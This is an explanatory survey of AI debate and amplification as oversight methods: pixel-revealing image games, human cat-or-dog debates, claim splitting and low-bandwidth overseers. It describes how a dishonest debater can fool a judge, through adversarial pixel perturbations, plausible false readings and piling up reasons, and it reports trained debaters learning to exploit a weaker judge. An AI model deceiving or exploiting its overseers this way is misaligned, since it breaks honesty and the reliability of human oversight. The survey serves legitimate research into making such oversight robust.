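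−log p_θ(y | M_θ(x))

Here y is the true label of image x and M_θ(x) is the mask that the agents produce. The judge's settings θ appear twice because changing the judge also changes what the agents show it. The agents don't learn. They only respond to the current judge, so training doesn't involve two learners adapting to each other, and the researchers found it stable.

Because the judge keeps changing, searching every possible game would take too long. The agents instead choose from a random sample of options, and every method uses 1,296 judge evaluations per image. The consultant picks from 1,296 masks. In a two-turn debate, the first agent considers 36 pairs of cells and the opponent considers 36 replies to each. In a four-turn debate, each player considers six cells per turn.

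The researchers ran each kind of debate with a shuffled control. The control judge sees four cells chosen in the same way, but in random order, so it can't tell which player revealed which cell. If knowing who revealed each cell helps, the ordinary debate judge should be more accurate than the control judge. The table gives the results on MNIST for consultancy and two-turn debates, first for judges that see only the cells and then for judges that also see the claims.

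| Game | Judge accuracy, claim hidden | Shuffled control | Selection accuracy, claim hidden | Judge accuracy, claim visible | Shuffled control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 95.8% | – | same | 94.4% | – |
| Debate, asymmetric | 92.3% | 87.0% | 92.6% | 93.3% | 94.1% |
| Debate, symmetric | 58.4% | 57.9% | 93.8% | 94.0% | 93.3% |
| Debate, late claim | 87.8% | 86.8% | 88.1% | 94.1% | 93.8% |

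With the claim hidden, consultancy did best. Training the judge had removed the weakness that made the consultant so unreliable with a frozen judge, and countering that weakness had been the opponent's main use. Under the symmetric rule, the first agent's labels were right 93.8% of the time, but the judge did no better than with random cells. As described above, the players usually agreed and then had no incentive to reveal useful cells.

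Judges scored about five points higher under the asymmetric rule when they knew who revealed each cell, and more than 11 points higher with four turns (85.2% against 73.7%). This may be only because the knowledge helps a judge that can't see the claim to guess it. If the judge knows which cells the first agent picked, it can work out which label they were meant to support. The result therefore may not support the idea that a judge should know how an adversary chose the evidence.

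Once the judge could see the claim, the benefit disappeared. The debates and their controls scored within about a point of each other and close to consultancy. The same was true of two-turn debates on whitened Fashion-MNIST, where consultancy reached 75.5% and the three kinds of debate reached between 75.3% and 76.1%. The judges that see claims have a somewhat different and narrower network, so the change can't be attributed to the visible claim alone.

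Training the judge made selected evidence more useful than averaging, at least on some images. On MNIST, with the claim hidden, the trained judge reached 95.8% under consultancy, compared with 93.5% for the frozen judge's ensemble. In a separate run on whitened Fashion-MNIST, a trained judge reached 76.6% under consultancy, 12 points more than an ensemble of random-mask judges with the same design. On CIFAR-10, the difference was less than one point.

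A judge trained on chosen cells might have learned a code, like the corner pixels that stand for "cat" and "dog". A code based only on position can't work in this setup. The agent maximizes its score regardless of the true label, so if position alone determined the score, it would make the same claim for every image, and the judge would be correct on about one image in ten. Codes that combine position with content are harder to rule out. The experiment did not test whether the chosen cells would also get a high score from a second, separately trained judge, or whether they occur mainly in images of the right class.

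### A judge that mostly believes the claim

When the judges could see the claim, judge accuracy and selection accuracy were almost identical in every game. The judges had learned to give the first agent's answer.

During training, the program corrects the judge each time it endorses a false claim, so the judge learns to give low scores to claims that don't fit the cells. If it accepted every claim, it would give every label the same high score, and the agent could claim anything. The agent has the judge's scores before it makes a claim, so it avoids labels the judge would reject. The judge therefore influences the answer, but its agreement with the final claim provides no further check on that claim.

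The arrangement works only as far as the judge can tell from four cells that a label doesn't fit. A false label that passes this test can score higher than the true one, and the agent will then claim it even though the agent sees the whole image. Training the judge more may not remove these errors, because a small judge may already be doing as well as it can. The perception in this game therefore happens in the judge, which has to assess in a single step how well four cells fit each label the agent considers.

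The arrangement failed under a slightly different training goal, in which the judge only had to estimate whether the claim was correct. The agents' labels fell to chance level with ten of the 13 judges and were right at most 20.4% of the time with the others, although the judges kept getting better at their own task. This could happen because, once most claims are false, a judge can do well by rejecting nearly everything, which leaves the agent with no incentive to return to true claims. The researchers advise training a judge to give probabilities for the possible answers instead, but they don't know how to do this when the answer is free text.

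### Adding one-bit messages

These agents could only reveal cells. To test a minimal form of argument, the researchers let them attach a message, either 0 or 1, to each cell. The messages had no meaning at first, so the judge had to learn how informative they were. The researchers used the late-claim rule with visible claims and compared each version with an otherwise identical one without messages.

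The messages made almost no difference. On whitened Fashion-MNIST, judge accuracy in two-turn debates was 71.9% with them and 71.7% without. On CIFAR-10 it was 45.4% with them and 45.9% without. The messages didn't help in consultancy either.

The agents used the channel, and the judge responded to it. But in debates, between 70% and 87% of the information in the first agent's bits was its own claim, which the judge could already see. The bits conveyed very little about the truth beyond that claim. This result may reflect the method more than arguments in general. Four bits leave little room for an argument, and the researchers acknowledge that training might have missed a better use of them even if one existed.

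### Limits of the comparison

The networks are small. Even with the full picture, the reference network reaches only 70.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10, so the experiment provides little information about judges that are good at recognising photographs. The researchers think larger judges might use an opponent in ways these cannot.

The sampled search is another reason for caution, because it may put debate at a disadvantage. The same 1,296 evaluations cover 2.2% of the consultant's masks but only 0.37% of the possible outcomes in a two-turn debate and 0.09% of the possible sequences in a four-turn one. More search helps with trained judges. In the whitened Fashion-MNIST run, consultancy rose from 73.6% to 76.6% when the agent could try 1,296 masks instead of 324. The researchers cannot clearly explain why four turns did worse than two with trained judges. Thin sampling is a plausible cause, since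 the two were nearly equal with perfect play against the frozen judge. In one CIFAR-10 test that gave both methods 144 masks, two-turn debate scored 46.0% and consultancy 44.9%, a difference the researchers estimate is not statistically significant.

Small differences are also hard to interpret because each figure for a trained judge comes from a single training run. Consultancy on whitened Fashion-MNIST scored 75.5% in one experiment and 76.6% in another that used a slightly different network and longer training. Gaps of about a percentage point between debate and consultancy could easily come from similar variation between runs or setups.

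The opponent also chooses two of the four cells, which is a serious disadvantage for the judge, who might have learned more from four helpful ones. Giving debate extra cells would make the comparison unfair, because protocols should be compared on the same amount of evidence. The researchers suggest giving the first agent three cells and the opponent one, which would keep the total the same and might preserve most of the threat from the opponent.

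Text-based experiments have often found a larger advantage for debate, but in the studies that *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarises, the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half of the time. The image consultant chooses its own answer (open consultancy), and with a trained judge it usually chooses the true one, which leaves an opponent little to correct. The researchers recommend checking whether the consultant's best strategy is deceptive before comparing debate with consultancy.

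The frozen-judge results have closer parallels in language experiments. In *Confirmation bias* (2025), judges agreed more often with stronger consultants and became less accurate as a result. An opponent doesn't always prevent this kind of exploitation. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), training debaters against a weaker language model improved accuracy on mathematical reasoning, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge.

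None of the image agents could explain anything, and the researchers doubt that arguments would help most in an evidence-only game. A judge with unlimited computing power could work out every argument that the revealed cells support, so hearing those arguments would add nothing. Arguments help a judge who has the evidence but can't do all the reasoning. The researchers propose next using models that handle both images and text as debaters and judges, while keeping a version without words for comparison.

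## People debating whether a photograph shows a cat or a dog

The machine players could reveal pixels but couldn't say what the pixels showed. In 2018 Irving and colleagues also built a version of the game for people, who can describe what they see. Two debaters see a photograph of a cat or a dog that is hidden from the judge. One argues for the correct animal and the other for the wrong one. It is best to assign the sides at random, because two people who chose their own might both tell the truth.

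The debaters talk to the judge and can draw rectangles on the photograph. The judge sees these rectangles on a blank background. What the debaters say and draw may be false, and only the single pixel that each may reveal is guaranteed to be genuine. Irving and colleagues suggest that people could play a similar game with a hidden Wikipedia page and a limit of one revealed word.

A judge can learn almost nothing about the animal in a photograph from two pixels. In this game, the pixels are useful mostly because the threat of revealing them discourages debaters from lying.

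### Why one pixel can be enough

As in feature debate, a debater who lies about a pixel loses because the opponent can expose the lie. If Alice says that a certain pixel is green and Bob leaves it hidden, the judge can take the claim as true, since Bob would have revealed the pixel if she were wrong. Even if Alice made a hundred such claims, Bob's ability to reveal one pixel would deter her from lying in any of them. Irving and colleagues conclude that the only real limits are the length of the debate and whether the judge understands it.

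This works only if the claim is precise enough to be plainly false and the judge treats one exposed lie as decisive, which people don't usually do when they listen to arguments. Irving and colleagues worry that if Bob makes one moving point and one weak one, and Alice shows that the weak one was misleading, the judge may still believe the moving one. They think judges may need explicit instructions about this.

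The threat also disappears once a debater has used the pixel. If Bob uses his pixel on a doubtful case, Alice can then claim anything about the rest of the picture.

### From a whole animal to one pixel

Irving and colleagues illustrate the game with a photograph of a cat, where Alice is honest and Bob lies:

1. Alice says the picture shows a cat, and Bob says it shows a dog. They disagree about the whole photograph.
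2. Alice draws a small rectangle and says that its centre is the cat's green eye. The claim has shrunk from an animal to one feature of its face.
3. Bob can't admit that this is an eye, and Alice could expose him if he denied that it is green. He says that the dog is playing in grass and that this is a blade of it. The claim gets no smaller here. They now agree about the colour and disagree about what the green thing is.
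4. Alice draws a thin rectangle and replies that a blade of grass would show green at the top or bottom of it. The claim shrinks again, to the colour of two small areas.
5. They continue until they disagree about a particular pixel and Bob can't think of a plausible way out. Alice reveals the pixel and wins.

The fourth move matters most because it turns a disagreement about meaning back into one about colour. Alice can make this move only because the judge already knows that blades of grass are long and thin. Bob might answer that fur hides the rest of the blade, and then Alice would have to find another flaw in his explanation.

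*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), an article calling for experiments on how people judge debates, gives a second example, a photograph of a long-eared puppy in front of a brick wall. Red, who argues for a dog, marks a floppy ear. Blue marks part of the same ear and calls it a cat's pointed ear. Red replies that part of the cat's head would then have to be next to it, where there is only brick. Blue says the ear is sticking out from behind the bricks. Red says there would then be an edge where the bricks cover the animal. Blue resigns after Red marks a rectangle that is all one colour, with no such edge.

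Neither player has revealed a pixel by then. If Red had named the colour and been wrong about any part of the rectangle, Blue could have won by revealing a single pixel from that part. Blue can see that no such pixel exists.

### The evidence from play

Both dialogues illustrate how the game should work, and neither comes from a scored experiment. The evidence that honesty wins comes from informal games at OpenAI, which the honest debater usually won. Irving and colleagues report that lying is "extremely difficult" once the players know the game, but they don't give the number of games or the win rate, and they leave formal tests to future work.

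Honest players may also have won because it takes longer to invent a detailed scene than to describe one, an advantage unrelated to the pixels. To be fair to the liar, Irving and colleagues usually limited how fast the judge could ask for information. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* describes a trick that ruins the game, in which the judge gives each player 15 seconds to name as many details of the picture as possible. The liar stumbles because he has to invent details that the honest player can read off. An AI system might not stumble, so a judge who wins this way learns something about human liars but very little about debate.

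Judges who only read a finished transcript would miss some of these signs. Practice also matters, because honesty might win among beginners even if skilled liars would beat it. The article cautions against running a full version of the experiment without more careful design, and also calls the task unrealistic.

No formal test of the photograph game seems to have followed. In the Future of Life Institute interview *AI Alignment through Debate with Geoffrey Irving* (2019), Irving called the human experiments preliminary and said the work was moving from images to language. The code for the game's website, OpenAI's *Single pixel debate game*, is archived, with no updates expected. The closest later experiment, described in *Empirical Progress on Debate*, hid a story from the judge instead of a photograph. Competitive debaters could show the judge certified quotes from the story, much as players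 of the photograph game could reveal pixels. The experiment also included the single-agent comparison that the photograph game lacked, but it tested reading rather than perception.

### What happened when people played it

The most detailed account of the game is by someone who played it several times in 2018. The player became more optimistic about debate, but found that single pixels settled much less than expected.

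Pupil shape was the only feature that a single pixel could reliably check. A cat's pupil is often a vertical slit, while a dog's is round. The debater arguing for a cat draws a tall, narrow box around the pupil, and the one arguing for a dog draws a square box. A pixel inside the square box but outside the narrow one should be dark if the pupil is round and the colour of the iris if it is a slit. This check can fail in dim light, when a cat's pupils are round too.

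Whiskers are good evidence for a cat, but one pale pixel could show a whisker, white fur or light reflecting off dark fur. It shows a whisker only if it is part of a thin line. The rectangles don't help much either, because drawing a diagonal line takes many small ones.

Most of the information reached the judge through the rectangles. A debater would mark the eyes, nose and ears and say which areas were which colour, and the layout of the face was often enough to tell a cat from a dog. The debaters did most of the perceiving, and the judge compared a labelled sketch with what they knew about animals, whereas in the digit game the judge had to recognise the digit from the pixels.

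The sketch can still mislead if its labels are wrong. The player thought a liar usually lost once the honest debater had pointed out the eyes and nose, but gave a photograph of a dark cat as an exception. A liar could claim that a spot on the cat's chest was the nose and describe the animal as a chocolate Labrador.

Some arguments depended on what the judge knew. In one game the player was honestly defending a tortoiseshell cat and argued that dogs never have that colouring. A judge who didn't know this would have had to trust the player. A confident liar could have invented a similar rule, and no pixel could have disproved it because it was a claim about dogs in general. In another game, with the player as judge, both debaters agreed that the animal had a colouring found only in dogs. The one arguing for a cat apparently didn't know that cats never have it.

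In one game, which the player heard about but didn't attend, the debaters sincerely disagreed about which animal a drawing showed. Both believed they had been told to lie, so each argued against their own opinion. The animal had huge round pupils, a pink triangular nose, pointed ears and fur that looked like a dog's but might just have been wet. Even agreeing on the colour of every pixel might not have settled which animal it was.

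### Agreeing on the pixels and disputing what they mean

The drawing shows the game's main weakness, which is that revealing a pixel settles a dispute only if the debaters disagree about its colour but agree about what the colour would imply. For example, Alice might say that a pixel is dark and that a dark pixel there would mean a nose. If Bob accepts what a dark pixel would mean but says this one is light, revealing it settles the dispute. If he agrees that it is dark but says it is chest fur, revealing it does not settle the dispute.

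Alice's answer to the blade of grass shows how an honest debater can sometimes escape this. A false reading usually implies something about other pixels, and if one of those implications is wrong, the debaters are again arguing about colour. The liar is safe only if the false reading fits every pixel the honest debater can think of. Such a reading is harder to find for a sharp photograph of a cat in daylight than for a dark photograph, and an ambiguous drawing may support two readings equally well. The game therefore works best on pictures that would leave anyone who saw them sure of the answer.

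A liar can also win by giving more reasons than the honest debater can disprove. The player imagined a debater who gives five separate reasons for thinking the animal is a dog. The honest debater can disprove perhaps one of them, which uses up the only pixel. That would be enough to win under the rule that one exposed lie loses the game, but if the reasons are interpretations rather than statements about colour, the liar can call the mistake an honest misreading and keep the other four.

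When an argument rests on many weak clues, Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters state how confident they are in each point. An opponent can then attack a weak point only if the debater has overstated that confidence. The right answer for the drawing might then be "60% cat". The researchers say such debates need testing, since people often find probabilistic arguments hard to judge.

### Would more precise claims help?

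Readers of the player's account proposed several remedies, including having the debaters give exact colour values instead of impressions. Computers usually store a colour as three numbers from 0 to 255, for red, green and blue, so a debater could say "64, 64, 64" instead of "dark grey", which leaves room for argument. The judge could rule against any debater who gave impressions, and AI debaters would learn to stop giving them.

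Exact values prevent a liar from slightly misstating a colour. Without them, a liar can call a light grey pixel medium grey, and the honest debater has to decide whether to use the only reveal on such a small lie or save it for a bigger one. But even with exact values, the judge may need to compare pixels to interpret a colour. In one game, a debater revealed a pixel that was supposedly part of a pupil, with a value of about 64 in all three colours. The debater hadn't lied about the pixel, which was dark but rather light for a pupil. The opponent then revealed a neighbouring pixel with a value of about 8, which showed the judge how dark the real pupil was.

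Banning impressions would also make the game much longer. Alice's opening claim about a green eye is an impression. The player defended such claims as compression, since "the eye is here" replaces a long list of numbers.

Another proposal was to list many pixels. The honest debater can state as many pixel values as they like, and the liar must either accept them or risk exposure. To show a whisker, Alice could list twenty pale pixels along a diagonal with dark ones on either side. Bob would have to concede that there is a thin pale line, but he could still say that it is a piece of straw rather than a whisker.

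The player imagined extending the list to the whole picture. Both debaters would describe every pixel, and each would name one pixel in the other's description for the judge to check. The honest debater could always name one that the liar got wrong, while the liar would have no errors to point to. The judge would then have a trustworthy copy of the photograph to look at. At one pixel a second, though, describing a photograph of 400 by 300 pixels would take more than 33 hours. The copy would also be useless to a judge who couldn't recognise the animal from the full picture, because the judge would still have to identify it without help from the debate.

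The reader who proposed the lists added that the lists needn't expose every lie. If honesty wins more often than lying, training should push both debaters towards honesty. But as with the network trained on debate results in 2019, this works only if the errors are scattered. If lies nearly always win on pictures of dark cats, a debater could learn to lie about those.

### A picture altered too slightly to catch

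The player also described a liar who doesn't need to tell any obvious lie. Image classifiers can change their answer when every pixel changes by a tiny amount. A liar could use a program to find the smallest change to the cat photograph that makes the classifier answer "dog", and then describe the altered picture as if it were the real one. If the program changes no colour value by more than 4 steps out of 255, every statement the liar makes about a pixel is almost right.

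A judge can defeat this liar by requiring the stated pixel values to match the image exactly, because a value that is wrong by a single step is then a provable lie. AI debaters can follow this rule easily, since they can read the values directly, but a person who misread a number would lose despite arguing honestly. If the judge allows small errors, the liar can stay within the margin, and the honest debater can't prove the lie by revealing a pixel. Outside digital images, most measurements have some margin of error, so a judge often couldn't demand an exact match.

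The trick is more dangerous when the judge is a machine, because changes this small usually fool a classifier but not a person, who would still see a cat in the altered picture. The player also thought of giving altered pictures to human liars. A liar who could describe a real picture of a dog, or a picture of a cat altered to look like a dog, would no longer have to invent details quickly. That would remove one of the honest side's unfair advantages and improve the experiment.

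### Teaching the judge

The remaining proposal was for the honest debater to teach the judge, for example by pointing to a textbook passage. This would work for the tortoiseshell cat if the rules let the judge look things up, because the passage would be as hard to fake as a pixel. It wouldn't help with the dark spot that might be a nose or chest fur, since no textbook covers that photograph. The reader who suggested it accepted that the judge may not be able to learn enough in some cases, and had no solution for them.

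Irving and colleagues see the same difficulty in debates generally. They argue that a judge may be able to check a step in a mathematical proof without understanding its terms, as long as the debaters agree on the premises and the step follows logically. But people constantly reason with concepts that nobody can spell out this way, such as those we use to recognise a nose, and these are hard to debate.

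OpenAI's next human debates used no pictures but ran into this problem too. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes work from the second half of 2019 that came to focus on physics puzzles, such as whether the water level changes when a floating ice cube with an air bubble in it melts. The dishonest debater often broke the problem down wrongly, then made claims that were each true but together led to the wrong answer. Early free-form debates didn't work reliably even when capable, motivated judges spent about an hour on them. Liars dodged questions, pretended not to understand them and steered the discussion away from their weak points. In response, the researchers changed the rules so that the debaters had to pick one disputed claim and argue only about that.

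## Splitting the claim instead of selecting the evidence

Making debaters argue about one disputed claim is useful only if settling that claim helps settle the original question. The digit game has no step that narrows the dispute to such a claim, because the judge has to recognise the whole picture from the sample the players choose. In the frozen-judge results of *quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments 2*, the opponent acted mostly as a regularizer, which is consistent with this account.

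The alternative is to split the claim into smaller claims, pick one that is in dispute, and repeat until the debaters disagree about a single pixel. The judge can then check that pixel without having to recognise anything in the image.

### Counting white pixels

Some questions about pictures split perfectly. Take an MNIST digit and ask how many of its 784 pixels are white, where "white" means a brightness above 127 on the scale from 0 to 255. The protocol that Irving and colleagues describe for counting primes needs hardly any change:

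1. Alice states a total for the whole picture.
2. She states how many of the white pixels are in the top half. Subtraction gives her figure for the bottom half.
3. Bob challenges one of the two figures.
4. Alice splits the challenged half in the same way, and they continue until the disputed region is one pixel.
5. The judge looks at that pixel.

Suppose the true total is 150, with 80 white pixels in the top half and 70 in the bottom, but Alice says 160. Her figures for the halves have to add up to 160, so at least one of them is wrong. If she says 80 and 80, Bob challenges the bottom half, where she has claimed ten white pixels that don't exist. She can spread the error so that each quarter is off by only five, but because counts are whole numbers, she is always wrong by at least one in some region. The disputed region shrinks from 784 pixels to 392, 196, 98, 49, 25, 13, 7, 4, 2 and finally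 1, which takes ten halvings. By then Alice has called a black pixel white, or a white one black, and the judge can see that she is wrong.

If Alice starts with the true total, she can give true figures at every step, and no challenge from Bob can win. The judge has done ten subtractions and looked at one pixel, without needing to know that the picture shows a digit.

In feature debate, the judge was asked almost the same question, what share of a picture is bright, and was still far from the right answer after seeing four pixels. Splitting works better because Alice can make claims about whole regions and Bob can challenge them. It even works for whether the number of white pixels is odd, which the judge can't determine from revealed pixels without seeing all of them. Alice says whether each half contains an odd or an even number, and if she is wrong about the whole picture, she is also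 wrong about one of the halves.

### Why "is this a 7?" doesn't split

These questions can be split because everyone accepts, before the debate starts, a rule for combining the answers for the parts into an answer for the whole. For the count, the rule is addition. A false total must therefore include at least one false part, so Bob always has something to challenge.

The question "Is this a 7?" has no such rule. The top half of a 7 has a horizontal bar that turns downwards at its right end, and the bottom half has a slanting stroke. Alice might claim that each half of the picture looks right. But the slanting stroke could also be the bottom of many 9s, and it might start far to the left of where the stroke above it ends. Both of Alice's smaller claims would then be true even though the picture isn't a 7, and Bob would have nothing to challenge.

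She could describe the halves in more detail, for instance by saying where each stroke crosses the cut and at what angle, and Bob could challenge those claims. But someone would still have to state which combinations of strokes and angles make a 7, which in effect means writing a digit recogniser by hand that covers sevens with curved stems, sevens with a bar through the middle and all the other ways people write them.

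A trained network would provide a rule that nobody has to write. It computes its score for 7 through a long series of simple arithmetic steps, and Irving and colleagues explain how to debate such a computation. Alice gives the results at the halfway point and at the end, Bob says which half contains the error, and they repeat this within that half until they disagree about a single step. Two debaters could use this method to establish what score a particular network gives a hidden picture, and the judge would check one multiplication or one pixel. That score wouldn't establish that the picture is a 7, so the judge would need some other reason to trust the network about 7s.

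The method also requires every step to have a definite result. Irving and colleagues point out that if a process involves chance, a dishonest Alice can choose the random outcomes so that each step is plausible but the final result is extremely unlikely. Many claims about pictures have this weakness because they are only usually true. As in the cat-or-dog game, a liar can pick an unlikely reading each time, with no single reading absurd enough to lose the debate. The honest debater can sometimes show that there are too many coincidences, but Irving and colleagues doubt that a clear demonstration always exists.

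Weighing evidence falls somewhere between counting and recognising. If each pixel were independent evidence for a 7, the debaters could split its total strength just like the count, but Irving and colleagues are unsure about evidence whose strengths can't simply be added. They also worry that the judge may have to understand the method of combining evidence before the debate can use it. Someone who knows nothing about probability can't check whether a debater has combined several uncertain clues correctly, and better arguments may depend on methods that nobody understands yet. A debater would first have to convince the judge that such a method is sound, which might be impossible. For pictures, a neural network is already such a method, since it combines pixels well in a way that people can't follow.

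### Judges who see only part of the debate

Halving scales well with the size of the picture. A ten-gigapixel image of the sky would take 34 halvings. Irving and colleagues note that even a simple average requires a debate of roughly this length, and that the debaters must name each subset in a way the judge understands. The left half of a rectangle is easy to name, but calling a subset "the pixels along the edge of the ear" already assumes that there is an ear.

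A longer debate may also be too much for the judge to follow. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate of 100 statements in which the judge can understand only three consecutive statements at a time. In theory, this limit needn't weaken the method. An amateur can judge a game of Go between experts by checking that each move is legal and then looking at the score, and the PSPACE result still holds for judges with this limit. In practice, Irving and colleagues suspect that people restricted this way would be weaker judges or make more mistakes.

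The counting game suits a judge with a small window, because the judge needs only the disputed region and Alice's figure for it from earlier in the game. An argument about what a picture shows is harder to follow in pieces. If a debater calls a dark spot the dog's nose in the fifth statement and chest fur in the sixtieth, no three consecutive statements include both claims. The opponent would have to quote the earlier statement, and the judge would need a record to check the quotation against.

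### Overseers with very small inputs

In amplification, nobody has to follow the whole argument. An overseer, who is a person or a stand-in for one, splits the questions and combines the answers. William Saunders's *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (2018) distinguishes two kinds of overseer.

A high-bandwidth overseer can look at as much of the material as time allows, with between 15 minutes and a day for each task. A low-bandwidth overseer can see only inputs from a limited set. This limit applies to both the original question and the answers to subquestions. If something is too big to look at, such as a photograph, the overseer can pass it to other copies unseen and ask them about parts of it.

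The limit is a security measure. Some input might turn an overseer against its task, perhaps a misleading philosophical argument, a blackmail threat or the human equivalent of an image that fools a classifier. One corrupted copy could pass the input on to the others, and this is more likely to happen in a system with more copies. If the set of inputs is small enough, people can search it for attacks beforehand.

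If the set of possible inputs is small, someone could write down the overseer's response to each one and replace the overseer with the resulting table. Saunders concludes that anyone who doubts that a very large number of table lookups could do a task should also doubt that a low-bandwidth overseer could do it.

Paul Christiano estimates how small is small enough in *Universality and security amplification*. A person who invents a question every 30 seconds, 40 hours a week, produces about 200,000 questions a year, so ten people produce about two million. If they look for dangerous questions on purpose, he expects them to find attacks at least ten to a thousand times as often as random sampling would, so a team could match a test of 100 million random questions. He feels fairly safe assuming that 10⁸ questions contain no attack and fairly unsafe assuming the same of 10³⁰, and he isn't sure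 where between the two attacks would start to appear.

Saunders treats these figures as counts of possible inputs and converts them into pixels and words. The range from 10⁸ to 10³⁰ corresponds to between 6 and 24 pixels with 16 shades of grey each (four bits), or between 10 and 38 words of ordinary English. The conversion is loose because Christiano counted random draws in which natural questions come up more often than strange ones, whereas Saunders counts every possible input once.

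### How large is a six-pixel input?

The judge in the MNIST game also sees six pixels, but it has too many possible inputs to be at the safe end of the range. Saunders's pixels have fixed positions and 16 possible values each. In the MNIST game, the players can pick any six of 784 positions, which gives about 3.2 × 10¹⁴ combinations. Each pixel has 256 possible values, which multiplies that number by 256⁶, or about 2.8 × 10¹⁴. The result is about 9 × 10²⁸ possible inputs, close to the figure that Christiano considers unsafe.

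This is an upper bound, because the players can't reveal black pixels and most combinations of positions and values never occur in a real digit. But even if every revealed pixel were pure white, the positions alone would give far too many inputs for anyone to check.

The counting game has far fewer possible inputs. At each halving the judge needs the region, Alice's total for it and her figure for one of its halves. If we count only figures that are possible for a region of that size, there are about 315,000 such inputs across all the halvings. The final look at one pixel adds 784 × 256, or about 200,000. One person working at Christiano's rate could go through all of them in under three years.

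| What the judge sees | Possible inputs |
|---|---|
| One pixel, 256 shades, any position | 2 × 10⁵ |
| Every step of the counting game | 5 × 10⁵ |
| Six pixels, 16 shades, fixed positions | 2 × 10⁷ |
| Four pixels, 256 shades, any position | 7 × 10¹⁹ |
| Six pixels, 256 shades, any position | 9 × 10²⁸ |

Seeing six grey dots is unlikely to lead a person to commit sabotage, so the danger that worried Christiano hardly arises here. The figures matter more when the judge is a classifier. Anyone could look for its confident errors by testing it on every step of the counting game, but there are too many sets of six pixels to test them all.

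### Debating down to a pixel and building back up

Christiano thinks that a low-bandwidth overseer could still classify images. Saunders quotes his description of playing three rounds of an early relative of the cat-or-dog game, inspired by Irving. One debater says that the picture shows a cat because it has pointy ears, and supports this by saying that two lines meeting at 60 degrees separate the left ear from the background. As in the later game, the claims get simpler until they reach a pixel. Christiano believes that the honest debater wins quite easily. The claims form a tree with the animal at the top and pixels at the bottom, and he expects amplification to be able to work through it in reverse.

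Three rounds are very little evidence, and working in reverse, from the pixels to the claim, is harder than it sounds. The honest debater has already seen the cat and only has to justify one claim about it. Amplification would have to start from the pixels, find where the brightness changes, join those places into lines, find which lines meet at about 60 degrees, and then distinguish the ears from other corners, such as those of a bookshelf. A trained system might learn to guess where to look, but that guess would itself be the perception that the overseer was supposed to break into steps.

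The steps near the top of the tree also need a rule for combining the parts, as the 7 does. Many dogs have pointed ears, and a pair of ears looks like a cat's partly because of how they sit on the rest of the head.

A commenter on Saunders's post argues that the method works only for categories whose differences the overseer can explain. Suppose the debate is about which of two similar-looking people a photograph shows. Their friends would know at a glance but, as with Polanyi's familiar face, might be unable to say how. Debaters could agree about every measurement of the face without anyone knowing which measurements belong to which person.

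Reference photographs of both people would help in this case, because a debater could point to a difference and the judge could check it. Debaters might be able to do something similar for digits by showing the judge labelled examples. The judge would still have to decide how much each difference matters, because two photographs of the same person also differ.

### Why debate needs fewer steps

In theory, debate and amplification are equally powerful, because PSPACE can be defined by either long adversarial games or deep recursion. Irving and colleagues argue that debate does better when only a few steps are available, and they again use the holiday as their example. If the judge can compare two destinations, a debate needs two moves, because Alice names the best place she knows and Bob names a better one if he can. Amplification has to compare the destinations with one another, so the number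 of levels grows with the logarithm of the number of destinations.

The same holds for naming what a photograph shows. With 1,000 possible labels, Alice names one, Bob names the strongest rival, and the judge compares the two, whereas a knockout tournament between the labels would take ten rounds. If the question is whether a picture contains any white pixel, a debater who says yes can point to one, while amplification would split the picture ten times and ask about all 784 pixels.

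Debate saves work in a different way when the task is counting. The debate also takes ten halvings, but it follows one path and looks at one pixel, because Bob knows where Alice's error is. Amplification has to collect an answer for every pixel and add them up, at least until the system has learned to count larger regions directly.

Irving and colleagues say that amplification would gain the same advantage if the part of the system that asks the subquestions trained against the part that answers them, to expose inconsistencies. Neither version makes the final comparison easier, so reaching it in fewer steps doesn't help a judge who can't tell a cat from a dog.

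### Could such an overseer compete?

Christiano accepts that some abilities are lost when a task is split. He gives the example of translation, which he credits to Wei Dai. Someone who has learned French from examples may be able to use that knowledge only by reading a sentence and translating it. If nobody in the system is allowed to see a whole sentence, the translations get worse. After enough splitting, the system may have no knowledge of French left and can only suggest consulting a dictionary. Vision is similar, since people learn to recognise cats by seeing whole cats.

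He proposes to keep splitting anyway and to recover the lost abilities from outside. The overseers wouldn't translate, but could work out how to use a translator safely. For images, this would presumably mean using an ordinary classifier and reasoning about when to trust it. That might be a sensible way to supervise perception, but the classifier would still do the perceiving.

Dai doubts that this escapes the problem. In *Can corrigibility be learned safely?*, he is mainly concerned with whether an overseer can still understand what a user wants, but his argument applies to any skill that people can't explain. A system that learns from outside experts in large pieces is open to the attacks that the small inputs were meant to prevent, while one that learns in small pieces misses the knowledge that shows up only in the whole. He also asks why people are needed at all if they carry out tiny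 mechanical steps like "human transistors", since a programmer could write the same procedure as ordinary code.

The reply in the discussion is that people might be able to write a procedure that works but is hopelessly slow, and amplification could train a fast system to give the same answers. Another part of the reply is that even a person who sees only very small inputs is more flexible than a hand-written program. For images, a procedure that examined every edge and corner and tried every way of combining them could be far too slow to run but still good enough to train a network. But someone has to find the procedure first. Assuming amplification works well at all, Christiano puts the chance at about 50% that it will rest on a small core of explicit reasoning that people understand. Otherwise, he expects a messy core learned from people.

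Saunders came away more nervous about the approach. He writes that with low-bandwidth overseers, people have to work out how to reason explicitly before the system can learn it, rather than the system learning to reason from people. Another commenter on his post says the scheme has a giant hole if unexplained human judgment gives better results and no amount of extra explicit work closes the gap.

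A compromise would be to give the overseer larger pieces, big enough to draw on some of what people know but can't put into words, yet small enough for others to search for errors. One commenter on Dai's post is unsure whether any size meets both conditions. For photographs, researchers can test the first condition by cutting a picture down until people stop recognising what it shows.

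## What people can recognise from fragments of a photograph

Vision researchers have spent years cutting photographs down until people stop recognising them. Although these studies weren't about debate, their results test its assumption that a human judge can learn something from a small, genuine piece of a picture.

### The smallest recognisable crop

Ullman, Assif and colleagues (2016), in *Atoms of recognition in human and computer vision*, looked for the smallest pieces of a photograph that people can still name. The search starts with a picture of a whole object. If at least half of the viewers recognise it, the researchers crop it slightly or lower its resolution and show viewers the smaller versions. They repeat this with any version that at least half of the viewers still recognise. They stop when most viewers recognise a piece but each slightly smaller version is unrecognisable to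 most of them. This piece is called a minimal image and can be as small as 10 by 10 pixels.

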